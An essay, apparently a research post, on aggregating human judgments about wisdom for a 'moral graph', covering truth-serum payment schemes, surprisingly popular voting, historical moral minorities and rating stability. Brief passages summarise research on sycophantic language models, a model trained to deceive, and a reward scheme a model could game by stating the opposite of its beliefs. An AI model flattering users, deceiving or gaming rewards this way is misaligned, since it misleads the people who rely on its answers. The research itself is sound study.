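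If raters overlook the habit, they predict between 40% and 70%, or about 54% on average. The same 58% is then more than they expected, so the false arrow stays. Raters may well overlook the influence of good writing. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh's students denied that rhyme made sayings more accurate, so they presumably would not have predicted its effect on others. An eloquent story could win surprising approval without containing any insight. Researchers could check for this by asking for predictions about sham stories too. If "yes" is surprisingly popular for moves between unrelated values, raters are underestimating how easily the stories persuade people.

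Raters also need to know whose answers they are predicting. The software in the 2024 study showed people stories close to their own values. If 75% of these sympathetic raters approve of a move to curiosity and correctly predict that 60% of Americans would, the move counts as surprisingly popular only because of who read the story. Assigning stories at random would solve this. Telling raters how the software chose the other readers might also help, and Prelec and colleagues suggest giving people information about the sample.

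Finally, a rater who understands the rule can cheat. Someone who wants curiosity to win could say yes and predict that nobody else will, which lowers the mean prediction and widens the gap between it and the actual approval. With fifteen raters, changing one prediction from 80% to 0% lowers the mean by more than five percentage points. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying raters under a scheme that rewards honest answers.

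## Paying raters for honest minority answers

The surprisingly popular vote works only if raters report their real opinions and predictions. Researchers can't directly pay for honesty because they can't check what a rater really thinks about patience and curiosity. If they instead pay raters for agreeing with each other, people with unusual views have a reason to hide them. Suppose a parent thinks patience is wiser than curiosity but expects only 35% of raters to agree. If raters earn a pound for matching another randomly chosen rater's answer, the parent expects to earn 35p for being honest and 65p for siding with the majority.

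In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 ways of paying for answers that nobody can check. He illustrates the problem with a game in which two players earn points if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better by typing "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. If a moral graph study paid raters for agreeing in this way, those with the most specialised knowledge would lose the most by sharing it.

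### The Bayesian truth serum

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes paying raters for answers that are more common than people predicted, whether or not a majority gives them. Raters answer the same two questions as in the surprisingly popular vote, but their replies are used to set each rater's payment rather than to choose an answer.

A rater's score has two parts. If a share $\bar{x}_k$ of raters gives answer $k$, and the geometric mean of their predictions for it is $\bar{y}_k$, everyone who gave that answer receives the information score

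$$\log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}.$$

The prediction score rewards accurate guesses about other raters. A rater $r$ who predicted a share $y_k^r$ for each answer receives

$$\sum_k \bar{x}_k \log\frac{y_k^r}{\bar{x}_k},$$

which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The total is the information score plus the prediction score multiplied by a weight, $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 1, all the raters' scores add up to zero, so one rater's gain is another's loss.

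In the invented example of the move from curiosity to patience, 40% of raters said yes and predicted 35% approval, while 60% said no and predicted 20%. If raters who gave the same answer also made the same prediction, the geometric means of the predictions are about 25% for "yes" and 74% for "no". With natural logarithms and $\alpha = 1$, the rounded scores are as follows.

| | Raters who said yes (40%) | Raters who said no (60%) |
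|---|---|---|
| Information score | +0.47 | −0.20 |
| Prediction score | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| **Total** | **+0.46** | **−0.31** |

The minority earns more, but raters have to answer before they know the results. A parent who favours patience expects 35% approval and knows that people who disagree will guess lower, so the parent expects an average prediction of about 24%. That would give "yes" an information score of +0.36 and "no" a score of −0.13. Someone who rejects the move expects 20% approval and an average prediction of about 22%, which would give "no" a score of +0.04 and "yes" a score of −0.11. Each expects to earn most by answering honestly, as long as the others do too.

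This works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, cite dozens of studies in which people who held an opinion thought it more common than other people did. Weaver and Prelec are more doubtful about the theorem's other assumptions. It requires everyone to start from the same beliefs and people with the same opinion to make the same prediction, but real predictions vary a lot. It also requires enough raters that no single answer noticeably changes the result. With fifteen raters for an arrow, each answer changes the share by almost seven percentage points.

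Honesty here means reporting what you think, even if it is wrong. Someone who believes that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania should say so, and can expect to earn the most that way. An honest rater can still score low. A high score doesn't show that a rater is wise, because if an eloquent story persuades more people than raters expected, everyone it persuades earns a bonus.

### Other schemes and coordinated answers

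The truth serum is one of the peer prediction methods, which score a rater's answer against other raters' answers. To use the original method, published by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser in 2005, researchers must know raters' shared starting beliefs and how a rater's own opinion changes what they expect others to say. Prelec's second question removes this requirement.

Aurélien Baillon's Bayesian markets replace the stated prediction with a trade. People who answer yes can buy an asset that pays out according to the share of yes answers, and people who answer no can sell it. Those who say yes expect a higher payout, so both sides should accept a price between their estimates.

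Versions for small groups compare each rater with one or two others instead of the whole crowd. Lehmann describes some that need only two or three raters, which would suit a moral graph better than the original.

When raters judge many stories, a payment scheme can reward two raters for agreeing about the same story and deduct for agreement between their ratings of different stories. Two people who approve of everything agree equally often in both cases, so they earn nothing. This would discourage habitual approval, but it requires raters to have several stories in common, and the 2024 moral graph study gave each person only three, chosen to suit that person.

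Raters can also coordinate on answers that reveal nothing. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, a 2016 paper on schemes for many tasks, notes that such answers could earn more than honest ones under early methods. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues that Lehmann reviews, online workers played a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly and soon settled on false reports that paid more. Workers paid a flat fee were more truthful. However, the game made coordination unusually easy and telling the truth took no effort, so the flat fee had an advantage.

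Under the truth serum, if everyone says yes and predicts that everyone will, all scores are zero. With $\alpha = 1$, the raters as a group neither gain nor lose by doing this. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, for a large class of schemes, honesty can't pay strictly more than an agreement by everyone to say yes when they mean no and no when they mean yes. Strangers on a survey platform are unlikely to arrange that. But they could all approve of every story without any agreement, because the stories already tend to draw approval.

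### Experiments that found more honesty

Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum by asking people which names and terms they recognised. In their first experiment, 133 people saw 72 items, 24 of which the researchers had made up. Some participants learned that a scoring method rewarded honesty and that the top third of scorers would earn $25. In the control group, a random third received $25. Within each group, some people also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

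People under the truth serum claimed to recognise fewer invented items than the control group and about as many real ones, even when they were paid to exaggerate. They also took longer, averaging 7 minutes 23 seconds compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds. In another experiment, participants who were paid based on their scores without any explanation claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests that people can learn from the payments themselves.

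The same researchers asked people how much of their earnings they would donate. People making real donations gave 44%, while people answering hypothetically said 77%. Under the truth serum, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. Lehmann also reviews a less successful test by Barrage and Lee, in which students voted on donating to a public good. With real money, 40% voted in favour. In hypothetical votes, 81% did so without the truth serum and 66% with it.

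In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), Frank, Cebrian and colleagues asked 3,854 online workers to flip a coin five times and paid them a cent for each head they reported. Workers reported tails 43% of the time in the control group and 47% under the truth serum. Honest reports would have averaged 50%, so the truth serum removed a little over half of the exaggeration. It also made reports more honest in a second experiment with dice. Showing people the score for each option made no significant difference there, so telling them that an algorithm could detect honesty probably caused most of the improvement.

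Lehmann criticizes most of the research because participants usually hear that honesty pays but not how the scoring works, so the experiments test whether people believe the announcement. The announcement may also be untrue, since honesty is the best strategy only if other people are honest and the theorem's assumptions hold. Researchers who want the public to trust a moral graph should be reluctant to promise raters that honesty pays when they can't guarantee it.

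### Two registered reports that found no benefit

Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022) repeated an earlier study by Schoenegger, in which the truth serum had changed answers to four of seven philosophical questions. Their paper, *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, is a registered report, which means a journal reviewed the study's design and agreed to publish before they collected data. This makes disappointing results less likely to go unpublished. They randomly assigned 706 people in Britain to one of four groups: the truth serum with a £1 bonus for the top third, the same bonus without the truth serum, ordinary pay, or ordinary pay with a prediction after each question. Participants rated statements on topics such as modesty, moral responsibility and whether torture is permissible.

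The truth serum produced no significant difference from ordinary pay on any of the seven questions. One question came close, with a p-value of 0.007006 against a threshold of 0.007. The study could also have missed small effects. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because nobody knows what the honest answers about torture are. In a comparison the researchers had not planned, making predictions without the truth serum changed answers to one question, so asking raters to predict other people's answers may affect their own.

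Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, asked 877 participants to rate ten statements that people might be embarrassed to answer honestly, including "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." A control group received ordinary pay, and two groups answered under the truth serum. One of those two groups received its first bonus halfway through, to show that the researchers really paid. If people were hiding unpopular opinions, the truth serum should have increased agreement with the statements.

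Agreement went down instead. On a scale from 10 to 50, the control group averaged 25.0 and the two truth-serum groups averaged 23.1 and 22.9. The control group's average was 0.36 standard deviations higher than that of the other two combined. The early bonus made no significant difference. Neville and Williams suggest that people who knew an algorithm was assessing them may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They also admit that they may have misjudged which answers were embarrassing. For instance, the participants were mostly under 45 and might not have been embarrassed to agree that younger workers are more productive.

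The successful experiments mostly asked about plain facts, such as whether a coin landed on heads, and often paid people to lie. The registered reports asked for opinions and offered no payment for any particular answer. Wisdom ratings are much closer to opinions, since a parent deciding whether a stranger became wiser has no observed fact to report and may form a view only when asked. I therefore expect a smaller benefit for wisdom ratings than for reports of coin flips, and Neville and Williams's result makes harm a real possibility.

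### Training language models with peer prediction

Researchers can train language models on these scores without explaining the rules to anyone. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt the user's opinion. They sampled 64 answers from the same model for each true-or-false question, scored them against each other, and trained the model towards the higher-scoring ones. On 100 test questions, a user's stated opinion changed the model's answer 23% of the time before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy when the user stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%.

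Three of the five models tested changed little on these questions. The reason for the improvement is also unclear, because rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much as rewarding the full score, which Mytsyk and colleagues' theory can't explain. Rewarding only the answers made the model give the same answer to everything. They also prove that a model could get the same reward by always stating the opposite of what it believes, though a model that starts out mostly honest is unlikely to end up doing this. They did not compare their method with rewards for agreeing with the majority.

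*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares peer prediction with majority voting as ways to train language models on mathematics problems. Three small models answered each problem in turn, and the last one saw the others' answers before giving its own. The researchers measured how much each earlier answer helped to predict the final one, and used this to decide how strongly to adjust each model. They separately trained the same models on answers chosen by majority vote. Peer prediction did better in all nine combinations of model and problem set, by 0.9 to 5.4 percentage points. But the researchers designed the method to bring each model closer to the group's pooled answer, so its success doesn't show that peer prediction protects a correct minority.

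In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) scored a model's answer by how much it helped a separate, often much smaller model predict another model's answer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, and further training on these scores restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. The researchers argue that majority voting can't handle long written answers and needs an honest majority, but they did not test majority voting in this experiment.

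Their own method sometimes needed an honest majority too. In one test with four models, it favoured deceptive answers once at least half of the models were deceptive, although it held up better with a weaker predicting model. The correlation between the method's scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to apply it to moral questions.

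### What payment could add to wisdom ratings

A payment scheme could help raters share unusual opinions they would otherwise hide. A parent who thinks the narrator learned nothing may still say yes because they expect most people to, or because the researchers seem to want that answer. The truth serum removes the financial reward for following the majority, but it can't remove other motives. A rater who cares how ChatGPT treats children may give up a small bonus to influence the result.

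Paying raters this way could also reward yes-saying. In the earlier example of raters who overlook other people's yes-saying, 58% approved of a move that was not a gain in wisdom, and the average prediction was 54%. "Yes" would then earn about +0.07 and "no" about −0.09. A rater who noticed this would learn to approve of more stories.

Researchers could test whether truth serum payments reduce conformity by adding them to the experiment that tells some raters a value is common and others that it is rare. Half of each group would receive a flat fee, and half would be paid under the truth serum. Both halves would earn the same on average and answer the same prediction questions. Suppose that, with a flat fee, approval is ten percentage points higher when raters believe the value is common. If that gap shrank to three points under the truth serum, the payments would probably be reducing conformity.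 If it stayed at ten points, raters might sincerely regard popularity as evidence of wisdom, in which case paying them to be sincere would not change their ratings.

Payment also wouldn't give raters insight they lack. A parent who has never waited out a child's boredom may honestly see nothing wise in patience, and a larger bonus wouldn't change that opinion. At most, the bonus might persuade them to read the story more carefully.

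## Whether a crowd could have identified past moral minorities

Nobody can look up whether patience is wiser than curiosity, but on some older moral questions nearly everyone now agrees with what was once a small minority. Researchers can use these questions to test any method meant to detect wisdom, by asking whether it would have ranked early opponents of slavery above people who accepted it if applied to the public of the time.

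### Three minorities

On 18 February 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed the first public protest against slavery in the American colonies. They addressed it to their fellow Quakers, some of whom owned slaves, and appealed to the Golden Rule. The local meeting and then the quarterly meeting passed the protest up to the yearly meeting, which declined to take a position. In 1758 the yearly meeting stopped letting members who bought or sold slaves take part in its business. It did not ban slave ownership until 88 years after the protest, in 1776.

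Around 1785, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that sex between men harmed nobody and that the law should not punish it. At the time, English courts could sentence men to hang for it. Bentham never published the essay, and the full text first appeared in 1978.

When the polling company Gallup first asked Americans about interracial marriage in 1958, 4% approved. Approval reached 20% in 1968, passed 50% in the 1990s and was 94% in 2021. We have no such figures for how many Pennsylvanians agreed with the Germantown settlers, or how many of Bentham's contemporaries privately agreed with him.

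Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that such cases are normal, and that our own society is probably committing some grave, large-scale wrong without knowing it. Nearly every past society did so while thinking well of itself. The Romans, for example, were proud of having given up human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. It would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to get everything right. If Williams is right, a method that misses such cases has a serious flaw, even for use today.

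Williams also counts the ways we could be wrong. Suppose we are 95% confident about each of fifteen separate matters, such as abortion, prisons and world poverty, that our practice is not a moral disaster. If the fifteen are independent, the probability that we are right about all of them is

$$0.95^{15} \approx 46\%.$$

The 46% figure depends heavily on the fifteen judgments being independent. If our confidence in all of them rests on one moral outlook, we might be right or wrong about most of them together, and the probability of no disaster could be as high as 95%. Williams thinks 46% is still too generous, because the real list is much longer and some of the dangers exclude each other. For example, we may be punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently, but not both, so the probabilities of the two errors add up.

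Even if Williams is right, we still don't know which of today's minorities to believe. On abortion alone, he describes two opposite possible disasters. Either a million deaths a year count as murder, or a million women a year accept life-changing burdens that morality never required. He also allows for mistakes that nobody has thought of yet. No rating method could find those, because a moral graph can only rank values that some participant has described in an interview.

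### Votes and transition ratings

A majority vote necessarily fails this test, because we chose cases in which the majority disagreed with the minority. A small panel might not even include anyone from the minority. Interracial marriage had 4% support in 1958, and at that level a panel of fifteen randomly chosen raters has a 54% chance of including no supporters.

Who counts as the majority depends on whom researchers ask. In 1860, 57% of South Carolina's population were slaves. A vote of everybody in the state would presumably have favoured abolition, so opponents of slavery were a minority only among the people whose opinions anyone would have collected. A study that recruits adults through an online platform has similar gaps, since children, prisoners and people in poor countries seldom take part.

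A moral graph has a better chance than a vote, because people can admire a change they have not made. Raters in 1750 might have read about a farmer who used to consider whether he treated his slaves kindly, and came to ask whether he had any right to own them. If 20% of raters already opposed slavery and all of them approved of this change, about 38% of the others would also have to approve for the arrow to get a majority. If only 4% had opposed slavery at the start, the figure would be 48%. In both cases, many people who held the common value would have to endorse giving it up.

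A crowd might have identified abolition more easily through a series of smaller steps. The Pennsylvania Quakers first discouraged importing slaves, then acted against members who traded in them, and only later against members who owned them. If software had matched the stories to raters' own values, as in the 2024 study, the last step would have been rated mostly by people who already refused to buy slaves. If a ranking algorithm can carry support from one step to the next, abolition could then have ranked highly even if most colonists would have rejected the whole change at once.

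A chain of small steps can also lead the wrong way. In the early nineteenth century, many white Southerners called slavery a necessary evil. In 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun called it "a positive good", and in the following decades many came to agree. Raters in Charleston in 1850 might well have thought that a slave owner who made this change had become wiser, because in their view he now understood his duties and no longer felt guilty about owning slaves. A moral graph would have recorded their approval as an arrow that looked the same as an arrow towards abolition.

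### The surprisingly popular vote in 1750

The surprisingly popular vote doesn't need a majority, or even a large minority. Suppose researchers in 1750 ask a hundred free colonists whether owning slaves is wrong, and 20 say yes. Everyone also predicts how many will say yes. The 20 opponents of slavery expect 30% on average, because they know others who think as they do, and the remaining 80 expect 5%. The mean prediction is

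$$0.2 \times 30\% + 0.8 \times 5\% = 10\%.$$

Actual support is twice the mean prediction, so the rule picks abolition. If the 80 had expected 24%, the mean prediction would have been about 25%, and the rule would have picked slavery.

The abolitionists have the same arguments and the same number of supporters in both cases, and are just better known in the second. The Germantown protest drew so little attention that it was forgotten until 1844, so Pennsylvanians in the 1690s could easily have underestimated how many people agreed with it. In 1835, abolitionists posted so many pamphlets to the South that a mob in Charleston burned the mail. White Southerners who heard about this may have thought abolitionists were everywhere. The rule could therefore have favoured abolition when hardly anyone was campaigning for it and counted against it once the campaign became effective.

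Stuart Armstrong's *Why is the surprisingly popular answer correct?* (2017) describes a harmless version of this problem. Suppose a headline about a beauty queen makes everyone think that other, more gullible people will now believe Canberra is the capital of Australia. Nobody's own answer changes, but people predict more support for Canberra. The right answer, Canberra, may therefore no longer be surprisingly popular.

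Very small minorities are also hard to identify because a few raters' guesses can push the predicted support for a view above its actual support. If one rater in ten finds the prediction too hard and just says 50%, the mean prediction is at least 5%, even if everybody else says zero. In that case, approval of interracial marriage could not have won in 1958, when it stood at 4%.

Bentham's case is harder still, because raters would have been afraid to answer honestly. Suppose 10% of Englishmen privately agreed with Bentham, half of them dared to say so, and the mean prediction was 6%. The rule would have chosen Bentham's view if everyone had been honest, but would have rejected it because only 5% reported agreeing. A bonus for honest answers would have done little to reassure raters who feared being hanged.

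### Homeopathy

The rule can favour beliefs that deserve to stay unpopular just as strongly. A commenter on Armstrong's post asked how the rule would handle the question "Does homeopathy cure cancer?" Homeopathic remedies, which are extremely diluted substances, don't cure cancer. But believers know that most people disagree with them, while others may underestimate how many believers there are. The table compares this question with the example from 1750, again using invented numbers.

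| | Actual support | Supporters predict | Others predict | Mean prediction | Rule picks the minority view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition, little known | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% | Yes |
| Abolition, well known | 20% | 30% | 24% | 25% | No |
| Homeopathy, little known | 8% | 20% | 4% | 5% | Yes |
| Homeopathy, well known | 8% | 20% | 11% | 12% | No |

Armstrong replied to a similar worry about conspiracy theories that if most people know about the theorists, their theory won't be surprisingly popular. That is correct, and it is why the rule would not select homeopathy, in the last row. But the rule would not have selected abolition, in the second row, for the same reason, since most people knew about the abolitionists.

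Another commenter suggested that the rule works for honest mistakes but not for tribalism. If you learn that many people disagree with you about the capital of Australia, you will probably look it up. People who believe in a drug-company conspiracy don't check, because they think they can already explain why others disagree. The distinction is useful for facts, but moral reformers nearly always have such an explanation too. Abolitionists thought, often correctly, that their opponents were defending their own profits. We therefore can't decide which dissenters to ignore by whether they have a ready explanation for the disagreement.

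Clinical trials can show that the rule was wrong to pick homeopathy, but no trial could show that it was wrong to pick a fringe moral view.

### What the dissenters knew

The theorem behind the rule assumes that people's votes depend on which answer is right. Armstrong explains the assumption by imagining that the Australian parliament secretly moves the capital to Melbourne. Since nobody outside parliament knows, nobody votes differently, and the rule can't detect the move.

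The same comparison is hard to interpret for slavery. We would have to imagine a world with the same ships, whips and auctions in which slavery was morally permissible, and ask whether fewer people there would have opposed it. Many philosophers think no such world is possible, because moral truths could not have been different.

This alone doesn't make the rule useless. Many people would guess that 91 is prime. It is necessarily 7 times 13, yet people who have tried dividing it by 7 know something the others don't. Moral dissenters could likewise have noticed reasons that most people had missed, in which case their votes would contain information.

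Some of those reasons were facts. John Newton, a former captain of slave ships, published an account of the trade in 1788 in which he described things his readers could not have seen for themselves. But other captains had seen the same things and carried on, so knowing the facts was not enough to turn someone against the trade. Slaves knew the most about slavery, but a poll at the time would have excluded them.

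Other dissenters noticed an inconsistency. The Germantown settlers asked other Quakers to apply to slaves a principle that every Quaker accepted. The rule may suit this kind of dissent best. Armstrong argues that when no agreed facts can settle a question, such as whether Picasso is better than Van Gogh, people's answers are informative only about some standard they share. On this view, "is killing wrong?" becomes "according to widely shared moral criteria, is killing wrong?" A minority could well be better than the majority at working out what those criteria imply.

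Judges, rather than a crowd, did something similar for interracial marriage. In 1967 the US Supreme Court unanimously struck down the remaining bans, relying on a guarantee of equal protection that had been in the Constitution for 99 years. A year later, a Gallup poll found that still only 20% of Americans approved of interracial marriage.

Bentham disagreed with his contemporaries about the criteria themselves. Most of them thought disgust and religious prohibition were good grounds for punishing people, while Bentham thought only harm was. His conclusion was wrong by the widely shared criteria of 1785, so a surprisingly popular vote that worked perfectly in Armstrong's sense would have rejected it.

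Prelec and colleagues suggest using the rule on questions whose answers nobody can check, including conjectures about public policy, history and law. For uncertain topics, they recommend wording such as "Given current evidence, is it more likely or not" that something will happen. This wording makes sense for climate forecasts. But on slavery, the best answer given the arguments circulating in 1750 may still have been wrong.

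### The minorities that history forgot

We remember the Germantown settlers because later generations agreed with them. A fair test must also include minorities that later generations rejected. Many American abolitionists also campaigned against alcohol, and saw both slavery and drinking as great evils that most people tolerated. Their successors won a national ban in 1919, but the country repealed it in 1933. Eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by controlling who has children, also began with a small group of reformers. From 1907, more than thirty American states passed laws allowing forced sterilisation, which most people now regard as shameful.

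Suppose historians collect 100 past minority views, of which later generations accepted 20 and rejected 80. Suppose also that the surprisingly popular vote would have picked 60% of the accepted views and 40% of the rejected ones. Someone who looked only at the accepted views would see that it picked 12 out of 20. But it would also have picked 32 of the rejected views, so only 12 of its 44 picks, or 27%, would be views we now accept. It would have been right about 60 of the 100 views, whereas a majority vote, which rejects all of them, would have been right about 80.

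A rule with this record would be too unreliable to decide which views are right, but it could help decide which to examine more closely, since 27% is better than the 20% we would get by choosing at random. Williams argues that a society which may be making an unknown mistake should keep its policies easy to change. He criticises the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 and which would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery, and recommends laws that expire unless people renew them. A company that trains a model on a moral graph could likewise let each arrow expire after a few years, and re-examine the rejected values that had more support than raters expected.

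The historians' verdicts are open to question too. We call the abolitionists right and the eugenicists wrong because most of us now think so, and popularity is the kind of evidence the test was supposed to improve on. In *Contra Huemer On Morals*, Scott Alexander discusses the philosopher Michael Huemer's argument that centuries of movement towards liberal values are evidence of objective moral truth. A character in the dialogue points out that Europeans had spent centuries colonising more and more of the world. Someone using Huemer's reasoning in 1750 could have concluded that colonialism was morally correct.

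The same character offers another explanation for moral change, partly from the economist Robin Hanson: people's values shift as their societies get richer. Slavery was most profitable where cotton grew, so Northerners gave up little by opposing it. Alexander's character expects people to suddenly start respecting animals once someone invents a good substitute for meat. If this is right, today's majority may condemn slavery partly because they now give up nothing by doing so.

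However, people who no longer profit from a practice may also judge it more fairly, for the same reason that we don't let judges hear cases in which they have a stake. The wealth explanation therefore doesn't show that our verdict on slavery is wrong, but it does make the change in majority opinion weak evidence by itself. Our confidence should rest mostly on what slavery did to people and on what former slaves said about it, which we would have reason to believe whatever most people thought. For a fair test, historians should choose views on which they have this kind of evidence.

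### Models trained on historical text

We can't ask the colonists of 1750 for their opinions and predictions, and people today are unreliable guides to the past. In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), 121 people talked to a language model trained on text from before 1930. They rated how much people a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest and good at 5.49 out of 7 before the conversation and 4.66 after it. If one short session can change people's picture of 1930 this much, their guesses about what colonists would have predicted are weak evidence.

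Some researchers hope that such models could stand in for the people of the past. The most ambitious attempt on moral questions is *ProgressGym*, by Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024). They further trained Meta's Llama 3 models on text from each century from the 13th to the 21st, producing two models per century. They put thousands of moral questions to the models and summarised the answers along 19 dimensions, such as loyalty and fairness. They wanted to find training methods that anticipate moral progress instead of preserving present values.

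These models are poor substitutes for past populations. They were built on Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, and another modern model had translated the old documents into modern English. When asked about God and the King, the 13th-century model replied that "in many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God", which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval person. The models for different centuries also gave similar answers to basic moral questions. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

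Their way of scoring progress also assumes what we want to test, because it rates a training method by how close the values it produces come to those of later centuries. A 15th-century adviser who foresaw and welcomed colonialism could have scored well by that standard, for the reason Alexander's character gives.

Other developers avoid modern text by training models from scratch. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several such models, whose training texts end between 1875 and 1930. These dates are all far too late for a poll of people who might have read Bentham in 1785. The largest model is Talkie, which Yakura's participants talked to. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page, the developers used etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals and encyclopedias to teach its conversational version to answer questions. Such sources are unlikely to contain much dissent.

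The debate over interracial marriage is recent enough for a rough check. Yakura and colleagues had Talkie complete sentences on 12 contested moral topics. Its output described interracial marriage as unsuccessful because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". For eight of the topics, they compared its usual answer with the majority view in the oldest Gallup poll on each, and the two matched on five. Coin tosses would match the majority on at least five of the eight 36% of the time.

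The model's many answers to one question are also not a sample of many people. Yakura's team drew 25 answers for each topic, but if five had favoured interracial marriage, that would not mean 20% of Americans did. The answers reflect what people wrote, published and preserved. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Benjamin Breen describes having Talkie produce personas, which were concentrated in London and included many physicians, journalists and gentlemen. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918 that continued a phrase about "the Jewish question" with an antisemitic newspaper column. We can infer from this that such columns were in print, but not how many readers agreed with them.

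Modern models can do better when told whose view to represent. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. One question was about the likely view of an Indian nationalist historian on British education policy, and a wrong answer came from a colonial government report. On tasks that required writing such passages, the best model, GPT-5.6, scored 71.7 and the conversational version of Talkie scored 32.9, on a scale where genuine passages average 90. Even the strongest models tended towards caricature, for instance by making female characters exaggeratedly pious. A caricature of an era leaves out the people who disagreed with it, whose views are the subject of this test.

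To apply the surprisingly popular vote to the Germantown settlers' view, we would need to know how many Pennsylvanians privately agreed with them and how many their neighbours thought agreed. Few surviving texts contain either number, and although a good model might one day write a convincing letter from a Pennsylvanian who agreed, the letter would not give us those numbers. Researchers could collect both numbers today by asking people a hundred contested moral questions and having them predict each other's answers. Readers in 2076 could then see which minorities the rule would have picked, although they would be judging those minorities by the majority views of 2076.

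## Whether ratings survive deliberation and reflection

Researchers can run a first check on wisdom ratings within weeks or months by testing whether raters still agree with their own answers after more time, thought or discussion. Participants in the 2024 moral graph study judged each story only once, so we don't know how many would have given the same answers a week later.

The idea that a moral judgment should survive reflection owes much to the philosopher John Rawls. In his method of reflective equilibrium, a person compares their judgments about cases with general principles and revises either until the two fit. According to an encyclopedia entry titled *Reflective Equilibrium*, the person should first drop judgments that change over time, that they have little confidence in, or that they made while upset. Rawls called the rest considered judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's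 *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes him as saying that these can be about anything from particular situations to first principles, so a wisdom rating could be one.

Considered judgments are still open to revision, so a rater who changes an answer for a good reason is doing what Rawls recommends. An answer that changes on a whim should not have counted in the first place. Rechnitzer and Schmidt argue in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough* against dropping any judgments at the start, because comparing and adjusting them later can deal with the distorted ones. A moral graph has no such later process, so there is a stronger case for checking its ratings before using them.

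### Asking again later

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as how many years of life they would gain and how many people depended on them. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of these choices were repeated in every session, with the order of the patients and details shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

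In the larger of two studies, the researchers analysed 52 people who completed at least half of the choices. When nearly everyone favoured the same patient, people gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time on average. When opinion was divided, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time a choice was repeated.

Haste doesn't seem to explain why people answer inconsistently. On one divisive choice between two patients, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. They were also less consistent when their other choices suggested that they gave the two patients similar priority. Wisdom ratings may often involve similarly close choices, because the two values in a story tend to be similar.

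Other studies found similar rates. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that 6% to 20% of answers changed, depending on the choice. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) had 288 people judge six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then judge them again about a week later. In 14% of cases, people switched sides on the seven-point scale, moving 3.6 points on average. An earlier project by Rehren, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments of general moral statements were about as stable as judgments of dilemmas, so the instability isn't limited to strange emergencies.

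We can estimate what this would do to a moral graph. Suppose every rater gives their usual answer 86% of the time. Two answers from the same rater then differ with a probability of

$$2 \times 0.86 \times 0.14 \approx 24\%,$$

because either of them could be the unusual one. If eight of fifteen raters approve of a move from discipline to curiosity, and researchers ask the same fifteen people again, there is a 44% chance that the majority disappears. If twelve approved the first time, the chance is only 8%. In reality some people waver much more than others. This brings the average rate of switching closer to 20%, but an eight-to-seven majority would still disappear more than 40% of the time.

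Larger panels help. If a share $p$ of raters would usually say yes, the expected share who say yes on a given day is

$$0.86\,p + 0.14\,(1-p) = 0.5 + 0.72\,(p - 0.5).$$

Random lapses, in which raters give an answer other than their usual one, can make 60% approval appear as about 57%. They pull the result towards an even split without changing which side is ahead. Researchers would then need about 375 raters instead of 190 to reliably tell this majority from an even split. They could also ask each rater three times and use the more frequent answer, which would match the rater's usual one about 95% of the time if the lapses were independent.

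Some people may have changed their ratings because they thought of something new, rather than through a lapse. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this by asking 241 of their participants a third time. People who had found a good reason to switch should have kept their new answer. Instead, the odds of a switch in the third round were about five times as high for people who had already switched on that dilemma as for people who had not. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind. Some of these people had not changed any ratings, and as a group they accounted for about a fifth of the switches.

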